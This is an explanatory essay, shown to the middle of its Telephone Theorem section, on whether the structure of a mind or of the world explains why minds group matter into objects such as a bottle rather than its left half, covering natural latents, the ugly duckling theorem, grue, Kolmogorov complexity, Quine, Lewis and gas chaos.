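# Does the structure of a mind explain why it divides the world into objects?

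## What is to be explained, and three ways to explain it

People and other animals divide what they perceive into objects and kinds of object, such as tables, dogs and puddles. The same matter could be divided in countless other ways that almost nobody uses. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked where the familiar divisions come from, and more recently artificial intelligence researchers have too. Much of the dispute is about how much the divisions depend on the world and how much on the mind. In *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* (2025), John Wentworth, who studies the mathematics of abstraction, asked why a water bottle seems a natural chunk of matter to think of as a thing, while its left half seems less natural.

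The left half of the bottle exists as surely as the whole bottle does, and it has a mass, a volume and a precise boundary. We need to explain why minds prefer to treat the whole bottle, rather than its left half, as an object. A few terms help to state the problem exactly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts and sets out three views of what they are: representations in a mind, abilities (such as the ability to tell cats from other things), or abstract objects like the meanings of words. Most cognitive scientists hold the first view, and the bottle question is easiest to state in its terms. On this view, a *concept* is a reusable unit of mental representation with which a mind treats many situations or pieces of matter as one thing or one kind. The concept of a bottle lets a person treat the object on the desk as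 the same thing from one minute to the next and as the same kind of thing as another in the fridge. An agent's *ontology* is the set of things, kinds and properties it uses to model the world. An *abstraction* is a summary that keeps some information about a system and discards the rest. For example, "a full bottle, standing upright" leaves out nearly everything about some 10²⁵ molecules of water.

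A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model includes to explain observations but that is not observed directly. Even an object in plain view can be one. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an introduction to Wentworth's work, uses the example of a ball. The mind receives a stream of visual and tactile data and infers a ball that would account for it. The bottle is a latent variable in the same sense.

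Whenever a parent points at a bottle and names it, the left half of the bottle is there too. The child's evidence therefore fits "bottle" and "left half of a bottle" equally well, but children learn the first meaning. *Inductive bias* is the term for whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. In *Natural Latents*, a paper on when one agent can express another's concepts, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. Babies must therefore do nearly all the work of picking out candidate meanings before they hear the word. This doesn't explain the preference, since babies might be born with it or might learn it from months of watching how objects behave.

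Wentworth's conjectured answer is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the claim that the world has good summaries which a wide variety of minds will learn to use. He launched a project to test it with *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (April 2021). In his slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he describes a summary as the information about a chunk of the world that is relevant "far away" from it. From across a room, a bottle's position matters, and perhaps how full it is, but the jostling of its molecules makes no difference. According to the hypothesis, most human concepts are small summaries of this sort. The hypothesis combines a claim about the world with a claim about minds, and a person could accept the first but doubt the second. Wentworth and Lorell study it because they hope to read the concepts inside an AI system and find among them a suitable target for it to pursue,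 as they explain in *The Plan* (2025), a yearly outline of their research.

### Three kinds of answer

Wentworth sorts the answers he knows of into three clusters, by whether they rely on translation between agents, the structure of the environment, or the structure of minds.

On the *translatability account*, an agent has reason to favour concepts that other models, including its own later ones, can express. Two people can talk about a bottle only if the word picks out roughly matching representations in both of them, and someone who learns chemistry will want their old concept of a bottle to keep working afterwards. The difficulty, made famous by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, is that two models can make exactly the same predictions while using quite different latent variables.

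Wentworth and Lorell ask when translation is nevertheless certain. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent also has a latent variable Λ that accounts for everything the two parts have to do with each other, so that given Λ they are independent:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]

This condition is *mediation*. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. She can be sure exactly when hers also satisfies *redundancy*, meaning that it can be worked out from either part alone: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*.

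Bob's latent determines Alice's because hers consists of information that X₁ and X₂ share, and any such information has to pass through his. For the converse, Bob may choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is to be a function of Bob's under either choice, X₁ and X₂ must each determine it alone, which is the redundancy condition. The bias of a die is an approximate case. The first 500 rolls and the next 500 give nearly the same estimate of the bias, and the two batches are independent given the bias. The theorem still applies with small errors of this kind.

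A bottle behaves much like the die. A glimpse of either its left or right side is enough to tell where the bottle is and which way it leans, but a scratch on one side reveals little about the other. The left half has no separate variable of this kind, because whatever fixes its position also fixes the right half's.

The result has limits that matter for the dispute between mind and world. Alice and Bob must already agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂, so some of the dividing happens before the theorem applies. Some environments also contain no natural latent. Where one exists, the theorem shows that translation is possible, but not that real minds use the latent. Wentworth and Lorell give only an intuitive argument that they do. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂, so a system that must pass its predictions through a channel of limited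 capacity will tend to settle on it. A commenter on *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* also asks why an agent would keep separate concepts for separate things when it could have one large summary of everything.

An *environment-structure account* explains an ontology by properties of the world that would hold for any agent in it. Wentworth's model case is a gas, whose chaotic motion wipes out information about all but a few quantities, such as temperature. To generalise from it, he would have to prove that information that travels far takes a certain form, at least approximately, and that this form splits cleanly into pieces that each involve only a few variables. For the bottle, the relevant fact would presumably be rigidity, which makes the two halves move together whoever is watching. However, the gas case concerns a property, temperature, rather than an object like the bottle. The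 same commenter notes that the account still needs to define what makes an object persist through time and what makes two objects instances of the same kind.

The *mind-structure account* explains the division into objects by how the agent is organised. Wentworth says the ideal result would be a proof that many kinds of mind, under many kinds of training or selection and with many different goals, converge on equivalent internal representations, but he has no such proof. He points to *Toward Statistical Mechanics Of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure*, a sketch of how training might determine the signals that one part of a network passes to another, and warns that its central guess may be false. The commenter doubts this account more than the other two, because people regroup their concepts from one context to the next, and signals between fixed parts of a network may be too rigid to correspond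 to such concepts.

Wentworth would like to develop all three accounts and find that they give the same answer, which he would regard as strong evidence that the answer is right. The strength of that evidence depends on how independent the accounts are. Natural latents are his example of a translatability guarantee, but *The Plan* presents them as a product of research into the structure of physical systems. If those two accounts agree, it will be partly because they share their mathematics, so an independent result about minds that gave the same answer would add more evidence.

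### Two claims under the name "mind structure"

Wentworth's ideal proof would show that all kinds of minds converge on the same ontology. The structure of any particular mind would then explain very little about its ontology, and the explanation would lie in how learning and selection work in general. This is the *convergent reading* of the mind-structure account. Several of his critics also explain concepts by the structure of minds, but they mean that a particular kind of mind produces particular groupings, so different minds would group things differently. This is the *divergent reading*.

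*Abstractions are not Natural* (Harwood, 2024) makes the general argument that when two systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems are alike. *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (Soto, 2024) recounts a conversation in which Soto pressed a related point and Wentworth agreed that an observer with different sense organs might arrive at different summaries. Wentworth's convergent reading therefore allows for some dependence on the observer. He expects capable minds to overcome much of this dependence, as people did when they built instruments to detect infrared light.

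The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky holds a graded version of the divergent reading. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, traced most of their disagreement about AI to this question and quoted Yudkowsky's earlier description of an AI's thinking as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In a milder reply, Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, since they are useful for pure prediction. He expects less overlap in concepts about possible actions, and least in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand" because nothing in it corresponds to effort. A commenter on *The Plan* adds "love" and "humor" as concepts that may come naturally only to minds built like human ones.

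The bottle is hard to place on either side of Yudkowsky's line. The fact that it moves as one body matters to anything that has to predict where it will go, but its ability to hold a drink matters mainly to creatures that drink.

The two readings make different predictions about an alien mind. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* imagines visitors from another planet who arrive without human concepts because they come from a different environment. The convergent reading predicts that if they observe Earth with senses that pick up some of the same data as ours, they will form some of the same concepts, whatever their brains are like. They would come to see bottles, and would have no more use for the left halves of bottles than people do. The divergent reading predicts that, however long they stayed, they would see bottles only to the extent that their senses, limits and goals resembled human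 ones. Otherwise they might divide a kitchen into objects in ways that people would struggle to follow. Wentworth gives a probability of about 10 to 20 per cent that Yudkowsky is basically right.

Both readings differ from what *The Plan* calls the "mind-first" approach, which is a method for learning about the physical world. Mind-first researchers train neural networks on data from the world, inspect how the networks represent it, and repeat this with other designs and datasets to see what recurs. The "territory-first" alternative studies physical systems directly and asks which of their properties make a given summary fit. A mind-first researcher can believe that the environment fixes everything and use the network only as a way to study it. But the method still depends on the answer to the bottle question, because if the divergent reading is correct, the representations found in a network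 will partly reflect the network itself.

### The parts of a mind that might matter

"The structure of a mind" covers at least four things, and an experiment can often change one of them while barely changing the others.

The *senses* determine which differences a mind can detect. In Harwood's simplest case, two systems are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other has a black-and-white camera, and only the first forms a concept of blue. A creature whose only sense was smell might never single out a sealed bottle.

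*Built-in architecture* is how a mind's parts connect before it learns anything, along with any expectations that evolution or a designer has given it.

The *learning process and its resource limits* determine which of the possible models a mind reaches. With unlimited memory and computing power, an agent could track every molecule and would not need the concept of a bottle. Real agents have to compress information, and how they learn to do so may matter as much as how much they can store. Another commenter on *The Plan* argues, without a worked-out proof, that training by small local improvements finds solutions made of separately useful pieces and practically never finds a large solution that is useful only when complete. If so, two learners with the same data could end up with different concepts because only one of them could reach a particular solution through small improvements.

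*Goals* make some distinctions useful. Someone who wants a drink can treat the bottle as one object, but a machine that sorts plastics for recycling does better to treat the cap and the body as two objects if they are made of different materials.

These four are not sharply distinct. Harwood says that a goal acts much like a selection pressure and that he would not object to merging the two. But separating them is useful because an experimenter can give two identical learners different goals and see whether their concepts change.

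### Varying one side at a time

An experimenter can test whether mind or world explains a grouping by holding the world fixed and varying the mind. If the grouping changes, the component that varied helps to explain it. If the grouping stays the same, the explanation lies either in the world or in something that all the minds in the experiment shared, and only testing a wider range of minds can show which. The experimenter can also place one kind of mind in different worlds. If the groupings change with the world, that points to the environment, whereas if the mind imposes the same groupings on every world, that points to the mind. Often both matter, and the useful finding is then how much each contributes. However, "the same world" can be ambiguous. Harwood's two cameras face the same scene but deliver different data, so changing a mind's senses also changes its effective surroundings.

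Much of the familiar evidence for shared concepts comes from cases in which neither the minds nor their environments varied much. Wentworth and Lorell cite the fact that human language works at all, the presence in neural networks of structures that people can recognise, and signs that different networks arrive at similar representations. This is a great deal of convergence, but two people who agree about a bottle have similar eyes and brains, hands of similar size, the same need to drink, and kitchens stocked with much the same objects. An environment-structure account predicts that they will agree, and so does the divergent reading, which traces their agreement to their likeness, so their agreement cannot favour either account. Language models are a less independent check than they seem because, as *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* notes, they learned mostly from text that people wrote.

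Disagreement can be just as uninformative. A person who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one, and every side of the dispute can accept that. The informative cases are those in which very different minds agree about the same world, or minds that differ in only one respect disagree about it. In a comment on Harwood's post, a defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis accepted that it would count against the hypothesis if systems in the same environment failed to converge because their goals or constraints differed. The defender added that the systems must have goals that reward general-purpose abilities and must have acquired those abilities. This condition is reasonable, since nobody expects a thermostat to have a concept of a bottle. But it requires a way to measure ability without referring to the concepts in question, because otherwise a defender could dismiss every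 mind that groups things differently as not yet capable enough.

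## Why likeness alone does not pick out groups: the ugly duckling theorem and grue

Immanuel Kant gave the mind-structure account its classic form in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He argued that people experience objects only because the mind arranges what the senses deliver in space and time and applies very general concepts to it, such as substance and cause. In his best-known summary, thoughts without content are empty and intuitions (roughly, what the senses deliver) without concepts are blind. Kant thought that any mind that has to make sense of sensory input needs these concepts, though he left open whether other beings perceive in space and time as people do. On concepts, his view is therefore closer to the convergent reading than the divergent one. But a concept as general as substance fits the left half of a bottle as well as the whole bottle, so explaining why people pick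 out the bottle takes something more specific.

### Counting shared properties

If every property counts equally, how alike things are in themselves cannot explain why people group them as they do. Satosi Watanabe, a theorist of pattern recognition, proved this in the 1960s. On such a count, a bottle is as much like a brick as it is like another bottle. He named his result the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it implies that an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

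A case with two yes-or-no features is enough to see why. Suppose the features are whether a thing is glass and whether it can hold a drink. They allow four kinds of thing:

| | Glass | Not glass |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds a drink** | glass bottle | plastic bottle |
| **Does not hold a drink** | marble | brick |

Here, a *predicate* is any rule that is true or false of each of the four kinds. With two options for each kind, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates. One is "glass", which is true of the glass bottle and the marble.

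A predicate that the two bottles share must be true of both, but it can be true or false of the marble and either true or false of the brick. That gives 2 × 2 = 4 shared predicates: "holds a drink", "holds a drink or is glass", "holds a drink or is not glass", and the trivial predicate that is true of everything. The glass bottle and the brick also share four: "is glass if and only if it holds a drink", "holds a drink or is not glass", "is glass or does not hold a drink", and the trivial one. The same reasoning applies to every pair, so any two of the four kinds share exactly four predicates.

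Blumson gives the general proof in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* With n kinds there are 2ⁿ predicates. Each kind satisfies half of them, and any two kinds share 2ⁿ⁻². So for any two kinds, exactly a third of the predicates true of at least one are true of both. Adding features doesn't change these proportions. According to 37steps, a website on pattern recognition, k yes-or-no features give 2ᵏ kinds and therefore 2 to the power 2ᵏ predicates. Ten features give 1,024 kinds, and any two of them still share a quarter of all the predicates.

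The American philosopher Nelson Goodman applied the same arithmetic to individual things. If the universe contained just three things, any two of them would belong together in exactly two collections. The bottle problem has this form if the things are particles, because two particles in the wall of a bottle share just as many collections as one of them shares with a particle on the moon. The whole bottle is one collection and its left half is another, and counting shared collections gives no reason to prefer either.

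Logic alone gives no reason to treat "holds a drink" as a real feature and "is glass if and only if it holds a drink" as a contrivance. Imagine people who have a single word, "matched", for things that are either both glass and able to hold a drink or neither. Their two basic features are "glass" and "matched". They recognise the same four kinds and the same sixteen predicates, but for them "holds a drink" is the contrivance, since it means "glass if and only if matched". Their judgements of likeness differ too. If we count only our two basic features, the glass bottle shares one with the plastic bottle and none with the brick. If they count only theirs, it shares one with the brick and none with the plastic bottle.

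Philosophers have tried to block the conclusion by denying that every predicate stands for a genuine property. David Armstrong accepted "and" properties, such as being red and square, where something has them, but he rejected "or" properties and negative ones. He also treated logically equivalent predicates as standing for the same property. Blumson, following an argument by John Bacon, shows that these rules exclude too many properties. Suppose something has the property of being red and square. "Red" is logically equivalent to "red, or red and square", which joins two properties with "or", so the rules exclude it. The same reasoning excludes "square". Each thing therefore ends up with a single property, and things that differ at all have no properties in common.

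Blumson's solution is to keep all the properties but give them different weights, and he works out some rules the weights should obey. An "and" property should count at least as much as each of its parts, and an "or" property should count no more than each of its parts. "Red or orange" should be able to count for more than "yellow or purple", even if the four colours count equally on their own. These rules exclude some weightings but leave many, and philosophers disagree about what would decide between those that remain. Goodman thought the weights reflect what matters to the people making the comparison, while David Lewis thought they reflect an objective difference between properties.

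The theorem therefore shows that any mind which groups things by likeness must favour some features over others, but not where that preference comes from. A defender of an environment-structure account can say that minds learn it from the world, where some properties cluster. Khalidi's encyclopedia entry *Natural Kinds* (2024) contrasts dogs with things that are round and green. Knowing that something is a dog lets a person predict much else about it, but Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls have little in common beyond being round and green. Anyone who thinks that categories are purely a matter of choice has to explain this advantage of "dog". Yet whether things form a cluster also depends on the features used to describe them. A vocabulary of words like "matched" could make a tight cluster look scattered, so the defender has to explain why the structure of the world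 supports one vocabulary over others, and not just report the clusters that show up in ours.

### Grue

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman showed that the same freedom to choose vocabulary causes a problem for prediction. Given a future date t, a thing is *grue* if it is green and observed before t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses give different predictions for emeralds that nobody observes until after t. The second requires emeralds not observed before t to be blue, but it doesn't require any emerald to change colour. In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe later proved a general theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

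People usually object that "grue" is a more complicated word than "green", since its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on which words one starts with. Let *bleen* apply to things that are blue if observed before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if observed before t, and bleen if not", so for that speaker "green" is the more complicated word. A rule to prefer the simpler hypothesis therefore selects the "green" hypothesis in our language and the "grue" hypothesis in theirs.

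Some philosophers distinguish "green" from "grue" by asking what would have been true if an object had not been observed. If nobody had ever looked at an emerald that a jeweller examined last week, it would still have been green, but it would not have been grue, because its being grue depends on its having been examined. A grue speaker can reply that the emerald would have stayed grue and so would have been blue. *Counterfactuals and Grue* distinguishes two ways of making this reply and argues that both fail. If that is correct, the world does give a reason to prefer "green". But a learner can't observe what an emerald would have been like if nobody had looked at it, so it must already prefer "green" to use this difference.

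Green and grue also differ in what a device needs to detect them. A light sensor can separate green things from blue ones, but a device that separates grue things from bleen ones also needs a clock and a record of who has looked at what. The light sensor needs no clock even if a grue speaker describes it as switching from detecting grue to detecting bleen. Eyes and nerves are physical devices too, which gives a reason to expect creatures with green-like concepts. This reason depends on what is easy to build, so it partly supports the mind-structure account and partly supports an explanation based on the physics that makes some minds easier to build than others.

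### What description length can and cannot settle

Computer scientists have a precise measure of simplicity. Choose a *universal* programming language, meaning one in which it is possible to write any program at all. The *description length* K(x) of some data x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints x. Goodman's objection seems to apply at once, because the number depends on the language. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each found in the 1960s that the dependence has a limit. For any two universal languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every x,

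|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

This *invariance theorem* holds because A is universal, so an interpreter for B, a program that reads and runs B programs, can be written in A. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program for x. K_A(x) is therefore at most K_B(x) plus the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. The same argument works with A and B exchanged, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

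Suppose c is 1,000 bits and one theory lets a speaker of A describe a large body of data in 5,000 fewer bits than a rival does. Changing languages can shift each length by at most 1,000 bits, so the description using that theory is still at least 3,000 bits shorter in B. Big differences in simplicity therefore don't depend on the language. For the same reason, a long random sequence has no short description in either language.

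The green and grue programs are too close in length for this to help. A program that predicts grue emeralds is the green program plus an instruction to switch colours at t, while in a grue language the green program needs the extra instruction. The difference may be a few dozen bits, which a change of language can easily reverse. Collecting more emeralds before t doesn't help, since both programs reproduce those observations perfectly. There is also no upper limit on c across all possible languages, because someone can design a universal language with a one-symbol name for any hypothesis, however strange.

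The bottle and its left half are just as close. In ordinary language, the left half is "the left side of the bottle, cut down the middle". In a language with a basic word for left halves, the bottle is "a left half together with its mirror image". Both phrases are short, so we can't use the theorem to rank the two.

A learner with an odd bias will at least recover from it, given enough data. Suppose a learner assigns probability w to the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, divides the rest among rival hypotheses, and updates by Bayes' rule as it sees each emerald. The surprise of each forecast is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. If all emeralds are in fact green, the learner's total surprise can never exceed log₂(1/w), however many it sees. With w = 1/1,000, the total stays below ten bits. A forecast that gives green a probability of a half or less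 adds at least one bit, so the learner can make at most nine such forecasts, including any in which it expects blue after t or some later date.

The bound doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen or how much harm they do. It is also of little use to a child who learns a new word from a handful of examples, and neither theorem explains the bias that the child brings to the word.

### Quine's answer: a sense of likeness that natural selection tuned

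In his essay *Natural Kinds* (1969), Quine accepted that learners need such a bias and argued from animal learning that they are born with one. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle, although nobody has taught it that the ellipse is closer. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes his conclusion: "Without some such prior spacing of qualities, we could never acquire a habit". For an animal with no such spacing, every new stimulus would be equally similar to the old one, as the ugly duckling theorem describes.

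Quine then asked why the innate spacing should suit the world. He answered that, so far as it does, natural selection is presumably the reason (reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). Animals whose sense of likeness led them to expect food where there was poison left fewer offspring. He added that people's standards of likeness change and multiply as they grow up, and that science eventually supplies more objective standards, based on theory and further from the animal sense of likeness.

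At first this seems to mean that the world explains the grouping after all. The mind has the bias, but selection produced it because of regularities outside the mind, and would have produced a different bias in a world with different regularities. On this reading, the mind is only a step in the causal chain, much as a thermometer is a step between the temperature of a room and the number it displays.

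The reading cannot explain why we don't expect things to be grue, because natural selection can only remove errors that have already had consequences. Suppose that t is next year and that some of our ancestors had grue-like expectations. Until next year, those expectations would work exactly as well as everyone else's, so these ancestors would have as many descendants as anyone else. A better explanation is that evolution never produced such ancestors, because an eye that tracked the date would need extra machinery and bring no benefit before t. This explanation depends on how organisms develop, so it involves the structure of minds as well as the regularities they face.

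Selection also favours what helps a particular creature survive, which need not match the divisions that would matter to every creature. Quine himself thought colour far more important in people's innate sense of likeness than in the workings of the universe. Khalidi similarly notes that the categories with a role in human evolution are not always those of the mature sciences. Two species in the same forest can have different senses of likeness and both be well adapted, if one eats fruit and the other insects. Changing the diet but not the forest would then change the grouping, so the creature's goals and limits would partly explain how it groups things.

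Quine's later remarks suggest that he didn't think the world alone determines how people group things. *On Two Underappreciated Motifs of Quine's Naturalism* (Hubálek, 2025) quotes a note in which Quine calls natural selection "the great solvent" and writes that it dissolves realism and idealism into each other. Quine adds there that relative similarity is objective but natural kinds are not, and that people project similarity onto the world from their own associations. Hubálek concludes that Quine is closer to anti-realism than to realism. Quine never doubted that a world exists independently of people. But he held that physical objects are posits, which people introduce to organise experience and keep because they work, and that what the world contributes to a theory can't be cleanly separated from what people contribute.

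Hubálek also quotes the line "Man proposes; the world disposes", which describes the division of labour between creature and world fairly well. Failed predictions rule out some ways of grouping, but usually more than one remains, and the creature's structure determines which of those it uses. On Quine's reply, how much the world explains about a creature's groupings depends on how many ways remain, and he had no method for counting them.

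### Lewis's natural properties and the design of concepts

Lewis gave the world a larger role than Quine did in determining which properties make things alike. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he agreed that counting shared properties is no use, because any two things share infinitely many. But he held that a small minority of properties, such as mass and charge, are *perfectly natural*. Two things are exact duplicates when they have the same perfectly natural properties, and the laws of nature are about these properties. Other properties are more natural the more simply they can be defined in terms of the perfectly natural ones. "Green" is therefore more natural than "grue", whatever language people speak. In terms of description length, Lewis held that the correct language is the one whose basic words name the perfectly natural properties.

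This is a very pure environment-structure account, and it has two large requirements. First, it needs some reason to think that human concepts line up with the natural properties. Vosgerau (2024), in *Ecological Empiricism*, describes a dilemma here. If nature determines which properties are natural, people may be unable to find out which they are, and if the mind determines it, those properties may have nothing to do with the structure of the world. Second, the account has to connect fundamental physics to everyday things, which, as Blumson points out, don't usually resemble each other in their fundamental physical properties. Definitions of "bottle" and "left half of a bottle" in terms of charge and mass would both be enormously long, and nobody has shown that the first is shorter by enough to explain why children learn "bottle".

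Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish cognitive scientist, treated similarity as distance instead of counting shared properties. In his theory, the things a person can tell apart are points in a *similarity space*, which for colour has dimensions such as hue and brightness. A natural concept covers a *convex* region, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. Grue isn't convex in a space with dimensions for colour and time of first observation. A turquoise thing lies halfway between a green thing first observed early and a blue thing first observed late, but it isn't grue.

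One way to get convex regions is to give each concept a *prototype*, its most typical point, and assign every other point to the nearest prototype. With ordinary straight-line distance, the points closer to prototype p than to prototype q all lie on one side of a flat boundary. A concept's region is the overlap of several such sides, which is always convex.

A space can still be divided into convex regions in a vast number of ways. Igor Douven and Gärdenfors narrowed these down in *What Are Natural Concepts? A Design Perspective* (2020) by asking how a good engineer would design concepts for a creature with limited memory and imperfect perception. The concepts should be few enough to remember but numerous enough to be informative. Each concept's prototype should represent its members well, different prototypes should be easy to tell apart, and the system should be learnable from a few examples.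 They propose that natural concepts are the ones that best balance these requirements.

As a one-dimensional example of this balance, suppose the space is a line from 0 to 1, with stimuli spread evenly along it. The best place for a single prototype is the middle, where the average squared distance to a stimulus is 1/12. Two prototypes do best at 1/4 and 3/4, which reduces the average to 1/48, and four can reduce it to 1/192. Each further concept takes as much memory as the last but improves accuracy by less, so the number of concepts the creature should have depends on its memory. Favouring distinct prototypes moves the best positions for two outwards from 1/4 and 3/4. The best positions would also shift towards 0 if most stimuli fell near it, or towards 1 if mistakes near 1 were especially dangerous.

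In the example, the stimuli come from the world, while the memory limit and the consequences of mistakes belong to the creature. The proposal supports the convergent reading to the extent that it predicts the same concepts for any well-designed creatures with the same space, limits and needs, but it supports the divergent reading once any of those differ. The proposal doesn't explain why a creature has the space it does. Grue could be a convex region, and green a broken one, in a space whose axes ran from grue to bleen. Gärdenfors, like Quine, suggested that evolution fitted the space to the world, but Vosgerau doubts this. He points out that the same patch of colour looks different against different backgrounds, so perceived colour partly reflects how the visual system works.

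Vosgerau proposes instead that natural properties are those a creature discovers by interacting with things, and that they reflect both the things and the creature's body and senses. A child who bumps into objects learns which ones resist and later forms the concept of being solid. Properties that show up in simple bodily actions are natural for thinking, whereas scientific measurement comes closer to the properties that matter in metaphysics, so a property can be natural in one sense but not the other. This idea gives a plausible answer for the bottle. A child who grabs the left half and pulls gets the whole bottle, because the plastic is rigid and the child's hand is big enough to lift a bottle but too weak to tear it in two.

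### Do these explanations undermine the belief in bottles?

If psychology can explain why people believe in bottles, the explanation may not require that bottles exist. Philosophers call this kind of argument a *debunking argument*. It tries to undermine a belief by showing that people would hold it whether or not it was true. Trenton Merricks drew attention to the problem for everyday objects in *Objects and Persons* (2001). Suppose particles are arranged in the shape of a bottle. They might make up one additional thing, a bottle, or they might only be many particles close together. In either case, light would bounce off them in the same way, and the eyes and brain would respond in the same way. Seeing a bottle therefore seems to be no evidence that the particles make up a single thing.

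People already accept similar reasoning elsewhere. Khalidi describes philosophers who trace the doctrine that natural kinds have hidden essences to a habit of thought that appears in young children. If that habit explains why some philosophers find the doctrine intuitive, their intuitions are poor evidence for it. But there are also independent reasons to doubt the doctrine. Khalidi reports that many philosophers of science think few natural kinds have a set of properties that all their members, and nothing else, must have. The sciences give no similar reason to doubt that bottles exist.

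Merricks accepted the conclusion for bottles and other lifeless objects. He argued that they do not exist, but that beliefs about them are nearly as good as true, because the particles really do have the arrangement that people take for a bottle. A less drastic answer is that any collection of particles makes up an object. Beliefs in bottles are then true, and a mind that divided the matter differently would also be picking out real objects. But this view implies that the left half of every bottle is an object, and that a bottle and the moon together make up another, though most people would deny that this second object exists. The view also needs an independent argument that objects are so plentiful.

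Amie Thomasson denied in *Ordinary Objects* (2007) that there is any further question to answer. Anyone who understands the word "bottle" can infer from particles arranged in the right way that there is a bottle. Asking whether the bottle exists in addition to the arrangement is then like asking whether a pair of gloves exists in addition to the left and right gloves. This seems the simplest reply, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks an object's existence can't follow from the meaning of a word. Daniel Korman defended the common-sense view in *Objects: Nothing Out of the Ordinary* (2015) that there are bottles but no objects made up of a bottle and the moon. He suggested that people can grasp facts about which things make up an object, so those facts help explain their beliefs about objects. But it is hard to say how this capacity could work, since the light reaching the eye is the same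 whether or not the things make up an object.

A more Kantian reply is that objects depend on the concepts people use, which would explain why the two match. This is hard to reconcile with objects that existed before anyone had concepts, such as the rocks of the early Earth.

Whichever answer is correct, the original question about the bottle remains. Someone who thinks that every collection of particles is an object still has to explain why people notice so few of these objects. Merricks, who denied that there are bottles, would also have to explain why people have a word for particles arranged like a whole bottle but none for particles arranged like its left half.

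## A gas in a box: when the world fixes the summary

People may have a word for a bottle but none for its left half because some facts about matter last and others vanish almost at once. If so, any mind that makes predictions would have to use the facts that last, whatever its senses or goals. This is the strongest argument for an environment-structure account, and a gas is the simplest example.

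### How collisions erase detail

An observer measures the position and velocity of every atom in a rigid, insulated box of argon, with a tiny error in each measurement. If the measured direction of one atom is slightly off, the atom drifts further from its predicted path the longer it flies, and strikes the next atom a little away from the expected spot. Because atoms are round, a small change in where they touch makes a much larger change in the directions they bounce. In argon at room temperature and pressure, an atom flies about two hundred times its own width between collisions, so each collision multiplies the error by a hundred or more.

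If each collision multiplies the error by 100, an error of 10⁻²⁰ radians grows to about one radian after ten collisions, and the observer can no longer tell which way the atom is going. An atom collides several billion times a second, so this takes a few billionths of a second. Better instruments hardly help, because predicting each additional collision requires two more correct decimal places. To follow the atoms for a thousand collisions, which takes less than a millionth of a second, the observer would need about 2,000 correct decimal places in every measurement.

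Errors in a few quantities don't grow. When two atoms collide, one gains exactly the energy that the other loses, so an observer who knows the total energy to one part in a thousand will still know it that well a year later. Collisions neither create nor destroy atoms, and the box keeps its size. (Collisions between atoms also preserve total momentum, but atoms exchange momentum with the walls.)

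After a very short time, the observer's best forecast therefore depends only on the total energy E, the number of atoms N and the volume V. Each atom is equally likely to be anywhere in the box. Its velocity v in any given direction has a probability density proportional to

exp(−mv² / 2kT)

where m is the mass of an atom, k is Boltzmann's constant and the temperature T follows from E = (3/2)NkT. Wentworth argues in *The Plan* that it makes no difference whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence, or how its mind works. All of them have some uncertainty about the starting conditions, and chaos in the gas leaves all of them with the same few useful quantities.

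### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth generalised the argument in *The Telephone Theorem*, which compares the world to the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. The original message is M₀, and the nth player hears Mₙ. Each player hears only the previous player, so the messages form a *Markov chain*, M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, in which each message depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. For a physical object, the messages could be the states of larger and larger shells of matter around it, since anything that travels from the object to the far side of the room has to pass through every shell.

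The *mutual information* I(M₀; Mₙ) is the number of bits that the nth message reveals about the original. It can't rise along the line, because no player can restore what an earlier player lost. It can't fall below zero either, so it must settle towards some fixed value. Leon Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* gives the exact condition for a step that loses nothing. Two neighbouring messages carry equal information about the original exactly when, for every pair of values m and m′ that can occur together,

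P(M₀ | Mₙ = m) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁ = m′)

A player who hears either message can then make the same forecast about the original. The forecast passes down the line unchanged, just as the gas's total energy stays the same from one moment to the next. The theorem is that, over a long enough line, only quantities that pass along unchanged carry information.

Suppose the original message consists of two yes-or-no answers. Each player passes on the first answer perfectly, so it stays intact however long the line is, but reverses the second answer 10 per cent of the time. The second player in line still has a good idea of both answers. After ten steps, the second answer is right about 55 per cent of the time and carries less than a hundredth of a bit of information about the original. After twenty steps, it is right 50.6 per cent of the time.

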